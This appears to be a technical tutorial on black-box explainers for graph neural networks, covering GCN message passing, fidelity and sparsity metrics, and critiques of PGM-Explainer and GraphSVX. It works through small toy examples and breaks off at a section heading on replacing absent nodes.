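# Explaining graph neural networks from their final-layer output alone

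## What a black-box explainer of a graph neural network may see

A graph neural network (GNN) takes a graph as its input. A graph is a set of nodes connected by edges, such as atoms connected by chemical bonds, bank accounts by payments, or papers by citations. A GNN predicts something about a single node (is this account fraudulent?), a pair of nodes (will these two people connect?) or the whole graph (does this molecule cause mutations?). Its output is a class or a number, without a reason. An explainer is a separate program that tries to supply the reason afterwards, usually by picking out a few nodes, edges or node attributes that the prediction depends on.

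Many explainers need access to the model's weights or gradients. A black-box explainer has only the output of the final layer. It queries the model by running it on graphs of its own choosing, then infers from the outputs which parts of the original graph mattered.

### From a graph to a prediction

A program stores a graph as two tables of numbers. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node, which holds that node's attributes. In Cora, a citation network that researchers often use for testing, the nodes are 2,708 documents and the edges are 5,429 citation links. Each document's row in $X$ has 1,433 entries recording the words in that document. The task is to sort the documents into seven classes.

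A GNN works in layers. Every node enters a layer with a vector (a list of numbers), which at the start is simply its row of $X$, and leaves with a new vector that mixes in information from its neighbours. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, break this into three steps. The layer computes a message for each pair of neighbouring nodes, then aggregates the messages arriving at each node, then updates the node's vector:

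$$m_{ij}^{l}=\text{MSG}(h_i^{l-1},h_j^{l-1},r_{ij}),\qquad M_i^{l}=\text{AGG}(\{m_{ij}^{l}: j\in\mathcal{N}(i)\}),\qquad h_i^{l}=\text{UPDATE}(M_i^{l},h_i^{l-1})$$

Here $h_i^{l}$ is the vector of node $i$ after layer $l$, $\mathcal{N}(i)$ is the set of its neighbours, and $r_{ij}$ is the relation between nodes $i$ and $j$, such as the type of bond. This process is called message passing. GNN designs differ mainly in the three functions they use.

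One of the plainest designs is the graph convolutional network (GCN). Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, wrote its whole layer as one formula:

$$H^{(l+1)}=\sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right)$$

Each row of $H^{(l)}$ is one node's vector, and $H^{(0)}=X$. The matrix $\tilde A=A+I$ is the adjacency matrix with an extra edge from every node to itself, so that a node keeps some of its own information. The diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ holds the nodes' degrees (how many edges each has, counting the extra one). $W^{(l)}$ holds the weights that training adjusts, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. For each node, the layer takes the node's own vector and those of its neighbours, divides each by the square root of the product of the two nodes'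 degrees, adds them up, multiplies the sum by $W^{(l)}$ and applies $\sigma$.

Suppose three nodes are in a row, 1–2–3, with one feature each. Node 1 has the value 1, the others have 0, and the weight is 1. The degrees are 2, 3 and 2. After one layer, node 1 holds 1/2 and node 2 holds $1/\sqrt{6}$, about 0.41, but node 3 still holds 0. Node 3 changes to 1/6 only after the second layer, because information from node 1 needs two layers to travel two steps.

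The same reasoning holds for any graph. After one layer a node's vector depends on the node and its neighbours; after two, on the neighbours' vectors, which in turn depend on their neighbours. Each layer adds one step, so the prediction of an $L$-layer model for a node depends only on nodes within $L$ steps of it. Ying and colleagues name this region the node's computation graph and build their method on it. Vu and Thai (2020), in *PGM-Explainer*, use the same fact to save queries, since perturbing a node further away cannot change the answer. (The GCN has a small exception at the border. The degree of a node exactly $L$ steps away counts edges that lead further out, so deleting one of those edges can still shift the output a little.)

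Classifying a whole graph takes one more operation, the readout, which merges all the node vectors into one, for example by adding or averaging them. The experiments in *On the Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency of Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2022) use a typical arrangement of three GCN layers, a sum over the nodes, and a fully connected layer that classifies the graph. After a readout, every node can affect the answer, so the distance limit no longer helps.

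The last layer produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_c=\frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

A model may return logits, probabilities or a label, and the label gives an explainer the least information. With two classes, for example, logits of 2.2 and 0 correspond to probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. The label is the class with the highest probability.

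### Levels of access

An explainer could access this computation at several points. The table orders these points from least to most access and shows some well-known methods at the level they need.

| What the explainer reads | Methods that need it |
|---|---|
| Label only | Zorro |
| Class probabilities | SubgraphX |
| Logits | SubgraphX and similar methods, if run on raw scores |
| Last-layer node embeddings | CAM, which also needs the final classifier's weights |
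| Gradients | Sensitivity analysis, Guided BP, Grad-CAM, GNNExplainer, PGExplainer |
| All weights and hidden activations | Excitation-BP, DEGREE, GNN-LRP |

Zorro and SubgraphX both produce explanations using only queries to the model. Zorro adds nodes and features to its explanation one at a time. At each step it fixes the chosen ones, fills the rest with random noise, and checks how well the predictions still match the original. SubgraphX searches for an important subgraph, using the model's prediction to score candidates.

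The next level of access, node embeddings, marks the boundary of what a black-box explainer may see. These are the vectors that leave the last message-passing layer, before any readout or classifier. CAM (class activation mapping) scores each node's importance for a class as $(w^c)^{\top}e_n$, where $e_n$ is the node's embedding and $w^c$ is the classifier's weights for that class. This takes little computation, but it only works on graph classifiers that average their node embeddings and then apply one fully connected layer. CAM also relies on the assumption that a node's final embedding reflects that node's importance in the input, which *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a survey of the field, says may not be true. By the last layer, message passing has mixed information from the node's neighbours into its embedding.

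"Final-layer output" here means logits, probabilities or a label. Embeddings count as internal unless the model returns them. The distinction can be unclear, because in Kipf and Welling's two-layer model the last message-passing layer produces the logits, with no separate classifier after it.

The gradient of a class score with respect to an input measures how fast the score changes as the input changes slightly. Software computes it by back-propagation, working backwards from the output through every layer using that layer's weights and activations. Sensitivity analysis uses the squared gradient as an importance score. Guided BP does much the same but drops negative gradients during back-propagation, and Grad-CAM uses gradients in place of CAM's classifier weights. The methods in the bottom row of the table use each layer's weights to divide the prediction score among the inputs, layer by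 layer.

### Why GNNExplainer is not a black-box method

GNNExplainer, the method of Ying and colleagues, belongs among the gradient methods, though many readers will have seen it described otherwise. It attaches an adjustable number to every edge of the computation graph. A sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes each number into the range from 0 to 1, and the result acts as a dimmer on that edge. The method then looks for the mask $M$ that keeps the original prediction $\hat y$ as probable as possible:

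$$\min_M\; -\log P_\Phi\left(Y=\hat y \mid G=A_c\odot\sigma(M),\,X=X_c\right)$$

$A_c$ and $X_c$ are the adjacency matrix and features of the computation graph, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\Phi$ is the trained GNN. Extra penalty terms push the mask to be small and its entries to be close to 0 or 1. At the end, edges with low values are removed, and the rest is the explanation. The search uses gradient descent, so every step back-propagates through the whole GNN to determine whether to raise or lower each mask entry. The GNN's weights stay fixed, but the calculation needs them.

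PGExplainer needs even more access to the GNN. To avoid a new optimisation for every prediction, Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, trained one small neural network to score edges across many graphs. For graph classification, the score of the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ is $\omega_{ij}=\text{MLP}([z_i;z_j])$, where $z_i$ and $z_j$ are the nodes' embeddings. For node classification, the MLP also takes the target node's embedding. Training the scorer requires gradients through the GNN. Once trained, it can score the edges of a new graph without further optimisation, but it still needs the node embeddings.

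The literature is inconsistent about which explainers count as black-box. Ying and colleagues fairly describe GNNExplainer as model-agnostic, since it works on any GNN that fits the message, aggregate and update scheme. But a method that works on every architecture may still need access to the model's internals, and later papers often conflate the two ideas. *FSX* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives GNNExplainer as an example of the "model-agnostic (or black-box)" paradigm. *Graph Learning* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2025) says that explainers applied after training treat the model's parameters as inaccessible, then lists GNNExplainer, PGExplainer and even gradient-based methods among them. Luo and colleagues, however, class GNNExplainer as white-box. *A Survey on Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Kakkad, Jannu and colleagues, 2023) defines white-box methods as those that need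 internal parameters or embeddings, which clearly includes PGExplainer.

Part of the confusion probably comes from the word "perturbation". Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, describe a broad family of explainers as following a "Perturb-Query" pattern, and warn that the perturbed graphs can drift away from those the model normally handles (distribution shift). GNNExplainer changes the graph and checks the output, as black-box methods do, but its usual implementation multiplies the messages inside each layer by a soft mask, which an outsider who can only submit graphs cannot do.

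From here on, "black-box explainer" has the strict meaning given by Vu and Thai. The explainer may query the model any number of times and observe its predictions, but it may not back-propagate or perform similar operations that rely on the model's parameters. Under this rule, neither GNNExplainer nor PGExplainer is a black-box explainer.

An explainer may be limited to a model's output for several reasons. A company may offer its model only through an interface that accepts a graph and returns a prediction. An outside auditor may be allowed to test a model but not to copy it. In other cases, the code is the obstacle. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) tested gradient-based explanations on eight graph-learning methods but had to leave out two more, OFA and LLaGA, because their code did not expose the same per-edge gradients. Vu and Thai raised a similar problem with GNNExplainer,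 which needs a model that accepts fractional edges. They found that most GNN libraries of the time did not support them.

In practice, an explainer may also have less access than the strict rule assumes. Suppose a bank stores the payment network and its interface accepts only an account number. The auditor can then request as many predictions as she wants but cannot delete edges, so she cannot use a method that works by removing parts of the graph.

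### Scoring an explanation

Suppose an explainer has returned a set $S$ of parts, which may be nodes, edges or features. Let $N$ be the set of all the parts, and let $v(S)$ be the probability the model gives to the originally predicted class when only the parts in $S$ are present. Two scores then follow from queries alone:

$$\text{Fid}^{+}=v(N)-v(N\setminus S),\qquad \text{Fid}^{-}=v(N)-v(S)$$

Fid+ measures how necessary an explanation is by how far the probability falls when the explanation is removed, so higher is better. Fid− measures how sufficient the explanation is by how far the probability falls when only the explanation is kept, so nearer zero is better. Researchers average both over many predictions.

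These are the probability versions. The label versions replace each probability with 1 if the model still predicts the original class and 0 if it does not. A single prediction then scores 0 or 1, so *The GECo algorithm for Graph Neural Networks Explanation* (2024) describes a necessary explanation as one with Fid+ close to 1 and a sufficient explanation as one with Fid− close to 0. The probability versions are more sensitive, because they change when the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.55 even if the label stays the same. They can also be negative. In the experiments of *Explainability in Graph Neural Networks*, SubgraphX has an average Fid− of −0.1085 on a dataset of tweets, meaning the model was on average more confident with most of the graph removed. The survey counts lower values as better, but it seems safer to treat a large negative value, like a large positive one, as a change in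 the prediction.

An explanation that includes the entire graph has a perfect Fid− of zero, so size has to come into it. Sparsity is the share of the graph that the explanation leaves out:

$$\text{Sparsity}=1-\frac{|S|}{|N|}$$

The survey recommends comparing explainers at equal sparsity, for instance by having each pick the same percentage of edges. Some papers also combine the two fidelity scores into a characterization score, the harmonic mean of Fid+ and $1-\text{Fid}^-$.

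The other way to grade an explanation is to compare it with a known answer. For this purpose researchers build artificial datasets. In one that Vu and Thai use, the base is a random graph of 300 nodes, to which the makers attach 80 small motifs of five nodes each, plus some random edges. A node's label depends on its role in the graph, so the ground-truth explanation for a node in a motif is the motif. If $S^{*}$ is the ground truth, common scores for the overlap are

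$$\text{F1}=\frac{2\,|S\cap S^{*}|}{|S|+|S^{*}|},\qquad \text{Jaccard}=\frac{|S\cap S^{*}|}{|S\cup S^{*}|}$$

Both equal 1 for a perfect match. When an explainer ranks edges without choosing a set, researchers use ROC-AUC, the chance that a random ground-truth edge ranks above a random edge outside the ground truth.

Agreement with the ground truth is easy to interpret, but it compares an explanation with how the dataset's makers assigned the labels, and the trained model may tell the labels apart in another way. *Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) argues that explanations must reflect the model's behaviour even where it diverges from human-defined labels. For example, if a model recognises a five-node motif by one distinctive corner, an explainer that correctly reports only that corner will lose marks for missing the other four nodes.

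### Two small examples

The scores are easier to judge on a model simple enough to write out in full. The graph here has three parts, A, B and C, and an explainer can keep or remove each one, which makes eight possible queries. In the either-part example, A or B alone is nearly enough for the prediction, as can happen with two copies of a chemical group in a molecule, and C has no effect.

| Parts kept | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
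|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

In the both-parts example, the model needs A and B together, and C again has no effect. Ying and colleagues mention a case of this kind, in which an edge matters only if another path through the graph completes a cycle with it.

| Parts kept | none | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
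| $v$ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

As an explanation by itself, A has a Fid− of 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05 in the either-part example, which is very good, and a Fid+ of 0.05, which is very bad. A is therefore nearly sufficient but hardly necessary. In the both-parts example, both scores are 0.80, so A is necessary but far from sufficient. The pair A and B has a Fid+ of 0.80 and a Fid− of 0 in both examples, at a sparsity of one third. Fidelity therefore identifies the right pair in both examples, but the pair's scores don't distinguish the two models.

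The simplest black-box explainer removes one part at a time and records how far the probability falls. The score of part $i$ is $v(N)-v(N\setminus\{i\})$, which is the Fid+ of that part alone. Scoring all $n$ parts of a graph takes $n+1$ queries.

| Part removed | Fall in the either-part example | Fall in the both-parts example |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

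In the both-parts example, the method finds the two parts that matter, but the scores add up to 1.60, while removing both parts lowers the probability by only 0.80. In the either-part example, removing both A and B lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.10, but the scores of 0.05, 0.05 and 0 wrongly suggest that the prediction hardly depends on anything in the graph. Either part alone keeps the probability high, and the method misses this because it never removes both parts at once.

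Starting from the empty graph and adding one part at a time moves the problem to the both-parts example. A and B each score 0 there because neither has any effect without the other, while in the either-part example they each score 0.75. The two models differ in how the parts combine, and an explainer needs queries that change several parts at once to detect this. It can query all eight combinations of three parts, but thirty parts have more than a billion combinations, so it has to rely on a small sample of them.

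## PGM-Explainer: fitting a Bayesian network to the model's responses

PGM-Explainer, Vu and Thai's method, draws that sample at random. It perturbs many nodes at once, in hundreds of different combinations, and records whether the prediction changes each time. It then fits a Bayesian network to the records and offers the network as the explanation. (PGM stands for probabilistic graphical model, the family to which Bayesian networks belong.)

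A Bayesian network consists of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. The variables with arrows into $x_i$ are its parents, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the tables gives the probability of any complete set of values:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_k)=\prod_i P(x_i\mid \text{parents}(x_i))$$

The main advantage of this kind of surrogate model is its conditional probability tables. Unlike a sum of separate scores, a table can express that part A of a graph matters only when part B is missing. Vu and Thai object that earlier GNN explainers treated the contributions of a graph's parts as additive.

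### Collecting the data

For each query, the explainer perturbs each node independently with probability $p$. In Vu and Thai's version, a perturbed node keeps its edges, but its features become the mean over all nodes. The bit $s_v$ records whether the explainer perturbed node $v$.

If the GNN classifies nodes, one query returns a prediction for every node. The explainer therefore stores a second bit for each node, which records whether that node's prediction changed significantly. After $n$ queries it has a table with $n$ rows and one column for each node within $L$ steps of the target, where $L$ is the number of layers. If the GNN classifies whole graphs, there is only one prediction, so each node has just the bit $s_v$, and an extra column $t$ records whether the graph's prediction changed.

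The second bit can be misleading. If the target and another node share a neighbour, and perturbing that neighbour changes both of their predictions, the two nodes' columns will be related even if neither node influences the other. A fitted network may be able to show that both changes come from the neighbour, which a list of related nodes can't show.

The choice of perturbation also matters, and a NeurIPS reviewer questioned the one in Vu and Thai's paper. The node features are constant in five of the paper's six synthetic datasets, so replacing them with their mean changes nothing. The experiments on those datasets presumably used one of the other perturbations that Vu and Thai say they implemented.

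### Choosing the variables

Finding the best network for a set of variables is NP-hard, as *Graph Neural Networks Intersect Probabilistic Graphical Models* (Hua, Luan and colleagues, 2022) points out. A target may also have thousands of nodes within reach, so PGM-Explainer discards most of the columns before it fits a network. It must keep the target's Markov blanket, which is the smallest set of variables whose values make the rest of the table uninformative about the target.

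The theorems guaranteeing that PGM-Explainer keeps the Markov blanket assume that the data's distribution has a perfect map. A perfect map is a Bayesian network that implies exactly the independences that hold in the distribution, including those that hold only once the values of some other variables are known. Vu and Thai acknowledge that some distributions have no perfect map.

In a perfect map, the target's Markov blanket consists of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Let $S(v)$ be the set of variables that depend on $v$ when tested one pair at a time, including $v$ itself. Theorem 1 states that the blanket of the target $t$ lies inside a set that pairwise tests can find:

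$$\mathrm{MB}(t)\subseteq U(t)=\bigcup_{v\in S(t)}S(v)$$

The proof starts with the target's parents and children, which are in $S(t)$ because they depend on the target directly. A child's other parent may be independent of the target, but it depends on the child, which is in $S(t)$.

Theorem 2 covers the case in which the target has no children. The blanket is then just the parents, and $\mathrm{MB}(t)\subseteq S(t)$. Users can impose this "no-child" constraint on the explanation, which reduces the number of tests from order $N^2$ to order $N$ for $N$ nodes. With 100 variables including the target, that means 99 tests instead of 4,950. The network is also easier to read, because every variable in the blanket has an arrow pointing to the target. However, it may need more arrows and larger tables.

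Pairwise tests also need less data than the conditional tests in standard blanket-finding algorithms. Conditioning on five binary variables splits the data into 32 groups, so 400 samples would leave about 12 in each.

However, the algorithm departs from the theorems. After finding $U(t)$, PGM-Explainer ranks its members by how strongly they depend on the target and keeps only the top $M$, where the user sets $M$. This cut can remove a member of the blanket whose pairwise dependence on the target is weak.

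### Fitting the network

The explainer scores each candidate network $\mathcal{B}$ with the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

$$\mathrm{score}_{\mathrm{BIC}}(\mathcal{B}:\mathcal{D})=\ell(\hat\theta_{\mathcal{B}}:\mathcal{D})-\frac{\log n}{2}\,\mathrm{Dim}[\mathcal{B}]$$

The first term is the log-likelihood of the data $\mathcal{D}$ when the network's tables fit it as well as possible. The second term penalizes the network's size, with $n$ the number of samples and $\mathrm{Dim}[\mathcal{B}]$ the number of free parameters. A hill-climbing search changes the network step by step as long as the score improves. It may stop at a local optimum, but Vu and Thai found that it gave good results much faster than an exhaustive search.

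Under the no-child constraint, the explainer first fits a network without the target. It then treats all the selected variables as candidate parents of the target, drops any that add no information about it once the others are known, and draws arrows from the rest to the target. By Theorem 3, if a perfect map exists in which the target has no children, then as the number of samples goes to infinity, this network implies the same independences as that map.

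### Two examples it handles and one it misses

For the either-part and both-parts examples, we assume that perturbing a part has the same effect as removing it. We set $p=0.5$ and count the prediction as changed when $v$ falls below 0.5. The prediction then changes in the either-part example only if the explainer perturbs both A and B, while perturbing either one is enough in the both-parts example.

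| Probability of a change | Either-part example | Both-parts example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| When A is among the perturbed parts | 1/2 | 1 |
| When A is not | 0 | 1/2 |
| With or without C | 1/4 | 3/4 |

B behaves exactly like A. In both examples, with enough samples, the tests show that the outcome depends on A and B but not on C. This already improves on removing one part at a time, which almost missed A and B in the either-part example.

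Selecting the network by BIC score then gives the right one. With 400 samples, adding B as a second parent of the outcome, alongside A, raises the log-likelihood by about 139 and the penalty by about 6. Adding C as a third parent raises the penalty by 12 without raising the log-likelihood, so C is not included.

The pairwise tests don't distinguish the two examples, since perturbing A raises the probability of a change by 1/2 in both. They differ in the outcome's probability table, shown here with a third model in which the prediction changes only when exactly one of A and B is perturbed.

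| Parts perturbed | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-part example | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Both-parts example | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exactly-one model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A GNN could behave like the exactly-one model if it checks whether two nodes have matching features. Changing one node's features breaks the match, but setting both nodes' features to the mean restores it.

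PGM-Explainer fails on this model. When it perturbs A, the prediction changes only if B stays intact, and when it leaves A intact, the prediction changes only if it perturbs B. Each case gives a probability of 1/2, so the outcome looks independent of A and, by the same argument, of B. Variable selection therefore discards both. The theorems don't rule out this failure because they require a perfect map, and none exists here. Every pair of variables is independent, so a perfect map would have to have no arrows. But a network without arrows would imply that the outcome is independent of A and B together, when in fact they determine it.

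The cancellation is exact only at $p=0.5$. With $p=0.3$, the probability of a change is 0.7 when A is perturbed and 0.3 when it is not, so the tests would detect the dependence. Running the explainer at two values of $p$ would be an easy precaution.

The cut-off for a change also affects the answer. In the either-part example, removing A alone lowers the probability by 0.05. If the explainer counted any fall of more than 0.03 as a change, it would produce the same table as in the both-parts example and report that the model needs both parts.

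### Vu and Thai's experiments

Vu and Thai first tested the method on node classification in six synthetic graphs with known motifs. Each explainer had to return as many nodes as the target's motif contains, and accuracy measured how many of those nodes were correct. They compared PGM-Explainer with GNNExplainer and a version of SHAP, which assigns each part an additive score. Vu and Thai could not reproduce GNNExplainer's published accuracy with its default code, so they reported both the published figure and their own where they had both.

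| Motifs and base graph | Queries per explanation | SHAP | GNNExplainer, rerun | GNNExplainer, published | PGM-Explainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 houses, random graph | 800 | 0.947 | 0.729 | 0.925 | 0.965 |
| 100 houses, random graph | 800 | 0.741 | 0.750 | 0.836 | 0.926 |
| 80 grids, random graph | 800 | 0.872 | 0.741 | – | 0.885 |
| 60 cycles, tree | 1,600 | 0.884 | 0.862 | 0.948 | 0.954 |
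| 80 grids, tree | 4,000 | 0.641 | 0.842 | 0.875 | 0.878 |
| 80 bottles, random graph | 800 | 0.741 | 0.612 | – | 0.953 |

PGM-Explainer comes first in every row, but its lead over GNNExplainer's published figures is less than 0.01 on the two tree datasets. Its lead over the better of its two rivals is largest on the bottle dataset. Vu and Thai designed that dataset so that a node's role can't be determined from a single neighbour, which should favour an explainer that can represent combinations of neighbours.

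Later results weaken that interpretation. Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues (2023) reran these tests on a GCN in *Distill n' Explain*, which introduces an explainer that copies the GNN with a linear model. PGM-Explainer scored 97.5% on the bottles, but PGExplainer, which doesn't fit a Bayesian network, scored 98.2%. A baseline that never queries the GNN scored 99.9% on the bottles and beat every explainer on all six datasets. It ranks nodes by the entries of the cube of the normalised adjacency matrix, which roughly measure how well short paths connect each node to the target. High accuracy on these tests is therefore weak evidence that an explainer's output reflects how the GNN works.

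PGM-Explainer's accuracy also varied with the type of GNN. On the first house dataset, it was 97.9% for the GCN but 60.2% for a graph isomorphism network (GIN), another common design.

Vu and Thai illustrate the use of the fitted Bayesian network by explaining the predicted role of one motif node. With no information about the surrounding nodes, the Bayesian network gives a 47.2% probability that the node has this role. Knowing the state of one other node in the motif raises the probability to 65.8%. These are probabilities across the perturbed graphs, so 47.2% is not the GNN's confidence in its original prediction. A NeurIPS reviewer noted that the experiments check only whether the right nodes appear in the explanation. They do not verify the dependences between those nodes, which are the method's main selling point.

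For the third test, Vu and Thai trained a GCN on images of handwritten digits converted to graphs, in which each node is a small patch of similar brightness. They chose 48 correctly classified graphs and asked ten people to rate, from 0 to 10, how important the highlighted nodes seemed for the prediction. PGM-Explainer highlighted about three nodes per image and received much higher ratings than SHAP or a simple gradient method. But the raters could only judge which patches looked important to them, and the GNN may have relied on others.

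### The Bitcoin results

Vu and Thai's other real-world test used Bitcoin-Alpha and Bitcoin-OTC, two networks of 3,783 and 5,881 accounts whose owners rate how much they trust each other. The GNN classifies accounts as trustworthy or not. Since nobody knows which ratings the GNN relies on, they counted an account in an explanation as wrong if it had not rated the target account or had rated it negatively. PGM-Explainer had far higher precision than the other methods tested.

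Pereira and colleagues found a flaw in this protocol. The GNN had three layers, so accounts up to three steps away could affect its prediction, but the explainers could choose only from the target's immediate neighbours. Pereira and colleagues repeated the test twice, once with only the immediate neighbours as candidates and once with all accounts up to three steps away. The table gives the precision of the top three accounts, in per cent.

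| | Vu and Thai | Pereira and colleagues, 1 step | Pereira and colleagues, 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin-Alpha: PGM-Explainer | 87.3 | 87.3 | 67.0 |
| Bitcoin-Alpha: GNNExplainer | 37.5 | 86.3 | 80.1 |
| Bitcoin-OTC: PGM-Explainer | 83.3 | 83.3 | 63.0 |
| Bitcoin-OTC: GNNExplainer | 38.5 | 83.3 | 82.4 |

With candidates up to three steps away, PGM-Explainer falls behind GNNExplainer on both networks. For the top five accounts on Bitcoin-Alpha, its precision drops from 84.8% to 51.8%. One likely reason is that it runs many tests. At the usual 5% significance level, about 50 out of 1,000 irrelevant accounts will appear to matter by chance, and some may outrank the relevant ones.

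The comparison also has problems. To save computing time, Pereira and colleagues used only 500 accounts for the three-step test, compared with 2,000 for the one-step test. Under Vu and Thai's rule, an account two or three steps away always counts as wrong because it has not rated the target, even if the GNN relies on it. The lower figures therefore show that the original precision depended heavily on the restriction to neighbours, but not how faithful the explanations are to the GNN.

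In *Probing GNN Explainers*, Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2022) measured faithfulness without a ground truth. They kept only what each explanation marked as important and recorded how far the GNN's output moved, averaging over the original node and slightly altered copies of it. On the Credit defaulter graph, PGM-Explainer had the worst score of the nine methods, 0.283, compared with 0.020 for randomly chosen edges. On the citation network Ogbn-arxiv, it scored 0.413, slightly better than random edges at 0.431. The measure applies masks to node features and edges, while PGM-Explainer selects whole nodes, so converting its output to masks may explain part of the error. Its explanations were fairly stable, changing less than half as much as random edges when the Credit defaulter input changed slightly.

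### Cost and the library version

PGM-Explainer needs one query per sample, plus one for the original prediction. Vu and Thai used 400 samples for the digit images, 1,000 for the Bitcoin networks and between 800 and 4,000 for the synthetic graphs. For node classification, the same queries can be used to explain many nodes, because each query returns predictions for all the nodes.

The paper gives no running times, which two reviewers criticised. Pereira and colleagues found that PGM-Explainer could take up to an hour on their laptop to explain one prediction on Pubmed, a citation network of 19,717 papers, and they left it out of that test. Most of the hour probably went on dependence tests and network fitting, since a small GNN makes predictions quickly.

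PyTorch Geometric, a library for building GNNs, includes a simpler method under the same name that doesn't fit a Bayesian network (*Source code for torch_geometric.contrib.explain.pgm_explainer*). It returns a list of nodes and a p-value for each from a chi-squared test of dependence. By default, it takes 100 samples and perturbs each node half the time, replacing its features with random zeros and ones. For node classification, it counts a fall of more than 0.1 in the predicted probability as a change. Its output lacks the probability tables needed to distinguish the either-part example from the both-parts example.

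For graph classification, the code samples twice, first perturbing all the nodes and then only the most promising ones. Each time, it marks as changed the eighth of the samples with the largest falls, however small they are. This rule works badly when many perturbations have the same effect. With 100 samples it marks 12, but in the both-parts example about 75 samples have the same fall of 0.80, so the choice among them is arbitrary. If the sample frequencies match the probabilities, A's chi-squared statistic is about 1.5, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. In the either-part example, the statistic is about 14.

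The first round also appears to contain a bug. It tests each node against the column whose number equals the predicted class, but the outcome is in the last column. The default limit on the size of an explanation is one twentieth of the nodes, rounded down, which is zero for a molecule with fewer than 20 atoms. PyTorch Geometric users should set that limit by hand for small molecules.

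## GraphSVX: dividing the output among nodes and features by Shapley values

*GraphSVX* (Duval and Malliaros, 2021) gives every node and feature a share of the prediction, and the shares add up to the whole. It divides the prediction using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that splits a team's winnings among its players according to what each contributed. GraphSVX returns to the additive scores that Vu and Thai objected to, but it computes them from many combinations of nodes and features rather than by removing one at a time.

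### The Shapley value

Imagine that the parts of a graph join an empty graph one by one in random order. Each part gets credit for the change in $v$ when it joins, and its Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\left[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\right]$$

The coalition $S$ is the set of parts already present, and $n$ is the total number of parts. The fraction is the chance that exactly the parts in $S$ arrive before part $i$.

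The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values add up to $v(N)-v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: two parts get the same value if they make the same difference to every coalition.
- Dummy: a part that never makes a difference gets 0.
- Additivity: if $v$ is the sum of two functions, each part's value is the sum of its values for those two.

In the either-part example, A raises the probability by 0.75 if it arrives before B and by 0.05 if it arrives after. Each happens in half of the orders, so A gets 0.40. In the both-parts example, A adds nothing if it arrives before B and 0.80 if it arrives after, which also averages 0.40. B gets the same as A, and C gets 0. Removing one part from the full graph measures only how much it adds when it arrives last, and adding one part to the empty graph measures only how much it adds when it arrives first.

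### What the average hides

The two examples now have identical scores, so a chemist who wanted to change the prediction couldn't tell from the scores whether to remove both A and B or only one.

An interaction term separates the two cases. For a pair of parts, it compares the effect of adding both with the sum of their separate effects:

$$\Delta_{ij}(S)=v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)$$

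The Shapley interaction index averages this quantity over all coalitions $S$ of the other parts. A positive value means the parts reinforce each other, and a negative value means they are partly redundant. The table includes the exactly-one model that PGM-Explainer failed on, which gives a probability of 0.90 when A and B are both present or both absent, and 0.10 otherwise.

| | A | B | C | Interaction of A and B |
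|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-part example | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | −0.70 |
| Both-parts example | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Exactly-one model | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.60 |

The exactly-one model outputs the same probability for the full graph and the empty graph, so the total to divide is 0. The Shapley values are all 0 even though A and B determine the output.

GraphSVX doesn't compute interaction terms. In *GISExplainer*, Xian, Liu and colleagues (2024) criticise explainers that build a subgraph from the highest-scoring single edges, because edges can interact negatively. Their own explainer, which also uses only queries, grows a connected subgraph and accounts for these interactions at each step.

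### How GraphSVX masks nodes and features

When GraphSVX explains the prediction for a target node, the players are the target's own features and all the other nodes. Each query starts with two lists of zeros and ones, a feature mask $M_F$ and a node mask $M_N$, which together define a coalition. If a feature is absent, the target's value for it becomes the dataset mean $\mu$:

$$x'_{\text{target}}=M_F\odot x_{\text{target}}+(1-M_F)\odot\mu$$

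The other nodes keep their features. If a node is absent, GraphSVX removes all its edges.

This can also cut off nodes that are present. If node 3 is the target in the row of nodes 1–2–3 and node 2 is absent, node 1 has no route to the target and appears to have no influence, even when it is present. GraphSVX therefore restores one shortest path between node 1 and the target but neutralises the features of the nodes along it. On the two synthetic datasets with trees as base graphs, this raised accuracy by 19% on average. The paper's main text neutralises the features by using mean values, but its pseudocode copies the target's own features instead. The choice may matter because copies of the target could strengthen the original prediction.

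If the GNN classifies whole graphs, GraphSVX explains either the nodes or the features, but not both at once.

### What should replace an absent node?

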